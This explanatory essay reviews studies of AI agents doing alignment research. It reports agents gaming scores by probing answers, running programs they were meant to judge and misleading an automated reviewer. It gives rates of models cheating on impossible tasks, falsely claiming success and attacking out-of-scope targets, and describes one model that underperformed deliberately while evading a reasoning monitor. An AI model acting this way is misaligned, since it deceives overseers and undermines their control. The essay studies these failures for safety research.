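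In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student model was about eight times the size of its teacher, and both had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments in its own isolated workspace and shared findings and code with the others. The correct test answers stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR for each set of predictions an agent submitted.

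Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which in effect let them practise on the test.

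Some agents also cheated. One trick was to change the predicted answer to a single test question and check whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a maths version of the task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On a coding version, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and used only the chat task to develop methods because it was harder to cheat on.

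Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of the agents' two best methods on new kinds of task. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one method. But this was the test closest to real use, and a method that works only on the models and data where agents found it would do little to help align a new system.

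A more basic limitation is that calculating PGR requires the correct answers, which people won't have when the student is an AI whose work they can't evaluate. Developers would have to choose a method using problems they can grade, then trust that it also works on the ones they can't.

### Ten faults with ready-made tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied a similar approach to ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and receive a score.

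The score resembles PGR, but the ceiling is a perfect result on each benchmark. Chen and his co-authors combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other scores

$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.1} = 0.2,$$

or 20%, compared with 25% for an ordinary average. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero, so agents can't succeed by mastering a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

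For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence of transfer than those of the weak-to-strong experiment, although the models were still far smaller than the ones alignment researchers worry about.

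For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. This matters because on three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, and revision might have fixed some of those ideas. The human researchers may also not represent the best in the field.

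The agents' score also includes some luck, since it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error (standard deviation) of two percentage points, the winner would look about five points better than it really was. This luck does not explain the improvements on the unseen benchmark, but the comparison with people used the benchmarks the agents had practised on.

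Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups still relied on human research, since they read the same survey of published work and often followed it closely. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an earlier published technique. In a single trial without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The agents could draw on years of published work on these faults, which they could not do for a problem that nobody has yet formulated.

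In another experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, their best version scored 65% on a simulated-conversation audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a small example of a weaker AI helping to align a stronger one, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the agents had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65% score.

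The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) and reported none of the 39 as a success. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans. Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, confirmed each case, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating that one copy of the model fails to recognise in another, the blind spot Wentworth warned about.

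### Two papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.8 on work that had no automatic score. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training examples. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

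The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had repaired faulty machines and run hundreds of experiments without help, so engineering was not the problem. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the study of tabular data, the agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

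The same mistake would be dangerous in a safety assessment. If an agent tried six tests for a hidden objective, found nothing and reported that none existed, it would create the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft and raised many of the problems that the human graders later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents, by giving open-ended research something like an automatic score. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

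Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months developing their own answers and might have preferred those. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A lack of resources probably doesn't explain the failures, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the tabular study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, that agent spent its whole budget in about two days but made most of the same mistakes. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company deliberately limits, and newer models may do better.

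Chen's and Kirgis's teams both used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain their contrasting results. The software around the model differed, but so did the feedback. Chen's agents got a score after every attempt, so they could fail 149 times out of 150 and still succeed. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea was bad or the test was too weak.

This difference limits how much such agents can speed up alignment research as a whole. If half of the work can be scored automatically and AI does that half instantly, the research goes only twice as fast. Wentworth thought a twofold speedup would rarely decide the outcome. The larger gains that Lifland hoped for would require AI to do much of the work that needs judgement.

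### How often models cheat or overstate their work

People who delegate research depend partly on the agent's account of what it did. Developers test whether models give accurate accounts by assigning them impossible tasks and checking whether they report that they failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

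Several newer models do better. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often than earlier models, and even less often when told not to. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's reading of Anthropic's technical report, gives figures on how honestly models summarise their own coding. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its permitted target when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which models could falsify data labels during a simulated research project.

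| Behaviour | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats on impossible coding problems | 45% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Gives a dishonest summary of its code | 65.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 4.6% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Goes beyond its permitted target | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Falsifies research data labels | 36% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.17% (GPT-6 Astra) |

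These are large improvements, but most of the figures come from the developers themselves, and a good result on one test does not guarantee the same on another. Astra never went beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's test, but in simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to two in 500. The institute also looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none.

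Apollo warned that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often suspected it was being tested. It mentioned this suspicion in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

Deliberate underperformance is especially worrying in research because a sabotaged experiment may look like an ordinary failure. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model chose to underperform in secret. The newest models misbehave less in tests, but a low rate is harder to trust, at least in Astra's case.

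### Mathematics that a computer can check

AI systems are quickly getting better at maths, where a program can check their proofs but people have to judge whether the theorems matter. According to the Astra system card, the AI Security Institute tested models on maths problems they had to answer without written reasoning. The institute put Astra's limit at problems that take about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI systems also produce convincing proofs that are false, so human readers are a poor substitute for a checking program.

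Machine-checked proofs could help theorists who already have precise conjectures. A checking program would have rejected Wentworth and Lorell's faulty proof about natural latents. Repairing their larger argument also has a clear test of success, as does proving any of Demski's tiling conjectures that someone can state exactly.

Other gaps in the theory haven't been stated precisely enough for an AI to prove anything about them. Someone first has to turn ARC's idea of a "mechanistic" estimator and Wentworth's hoped-for grand theorem into exact statements.

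A checking program will also accept a theorem that is true but useless. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that a certain kind of agent never disables its off switch, and the AI adds two assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is valid even though no agent can satisfy the assumptions. People can guard against this by requiring an example of an agent that meets every assumption.

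There is no such simple safeguard against proving the wrong property. A proof that utility indifference gives an agent no reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed could be correct and still not show that the agent might leave a broken button unrepaired. Soares and his co-authors noticed this by thinking about what an off switch is for, which a proof checker does not do. If AI wrote the proofs and people chose the definitions, agent foundations would probably move faster but still be led by people.

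### Systems that nobody can grade

In all of these experiments, somebody could tell whether the work had succeeded. Wen's team had the correct labels, Chen's team had the benchmarks, and Kirgis's team had experts who had spent months on the questions. Nobody has tested whether AI agents can align a system whose behaviour their overseers can't evaluate, which the AI-assisted route eventually requires.

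Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong training itself can help with that problem. If agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train AI on tasks without clear success criteria. But the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution.

Researchers could run a partial test now by repeating the weak-to-strong experiment without giving any scores to the agents or their human supervisors. The supervisors would decide when the student was good enough and state how confident they were before an outsider revealed the correct answers. If they often accepted a poor student with high confidence, they would probably do at least as badly with a system smarter than themselves.

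Even for measurable faults, Chen and colleagues expect harder cases to slow the agents down. Some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to optimise. Others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. An agent with 48 hours can run dozens of half-hour experiments but only one two-day experiment. The researchers also did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which developers would want for any commercially useful model.

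None of these teams gave AI agents an open problem from agent foundations, the area where human researchers have made the slowest progress. The method Kirgis and colleagues used would suit a comparison between agents and human researchers on such problems. Theorists with a finished but unpublished result could give an agent the question behind it, without the definitions they had settled on, and grade the agent's answer.
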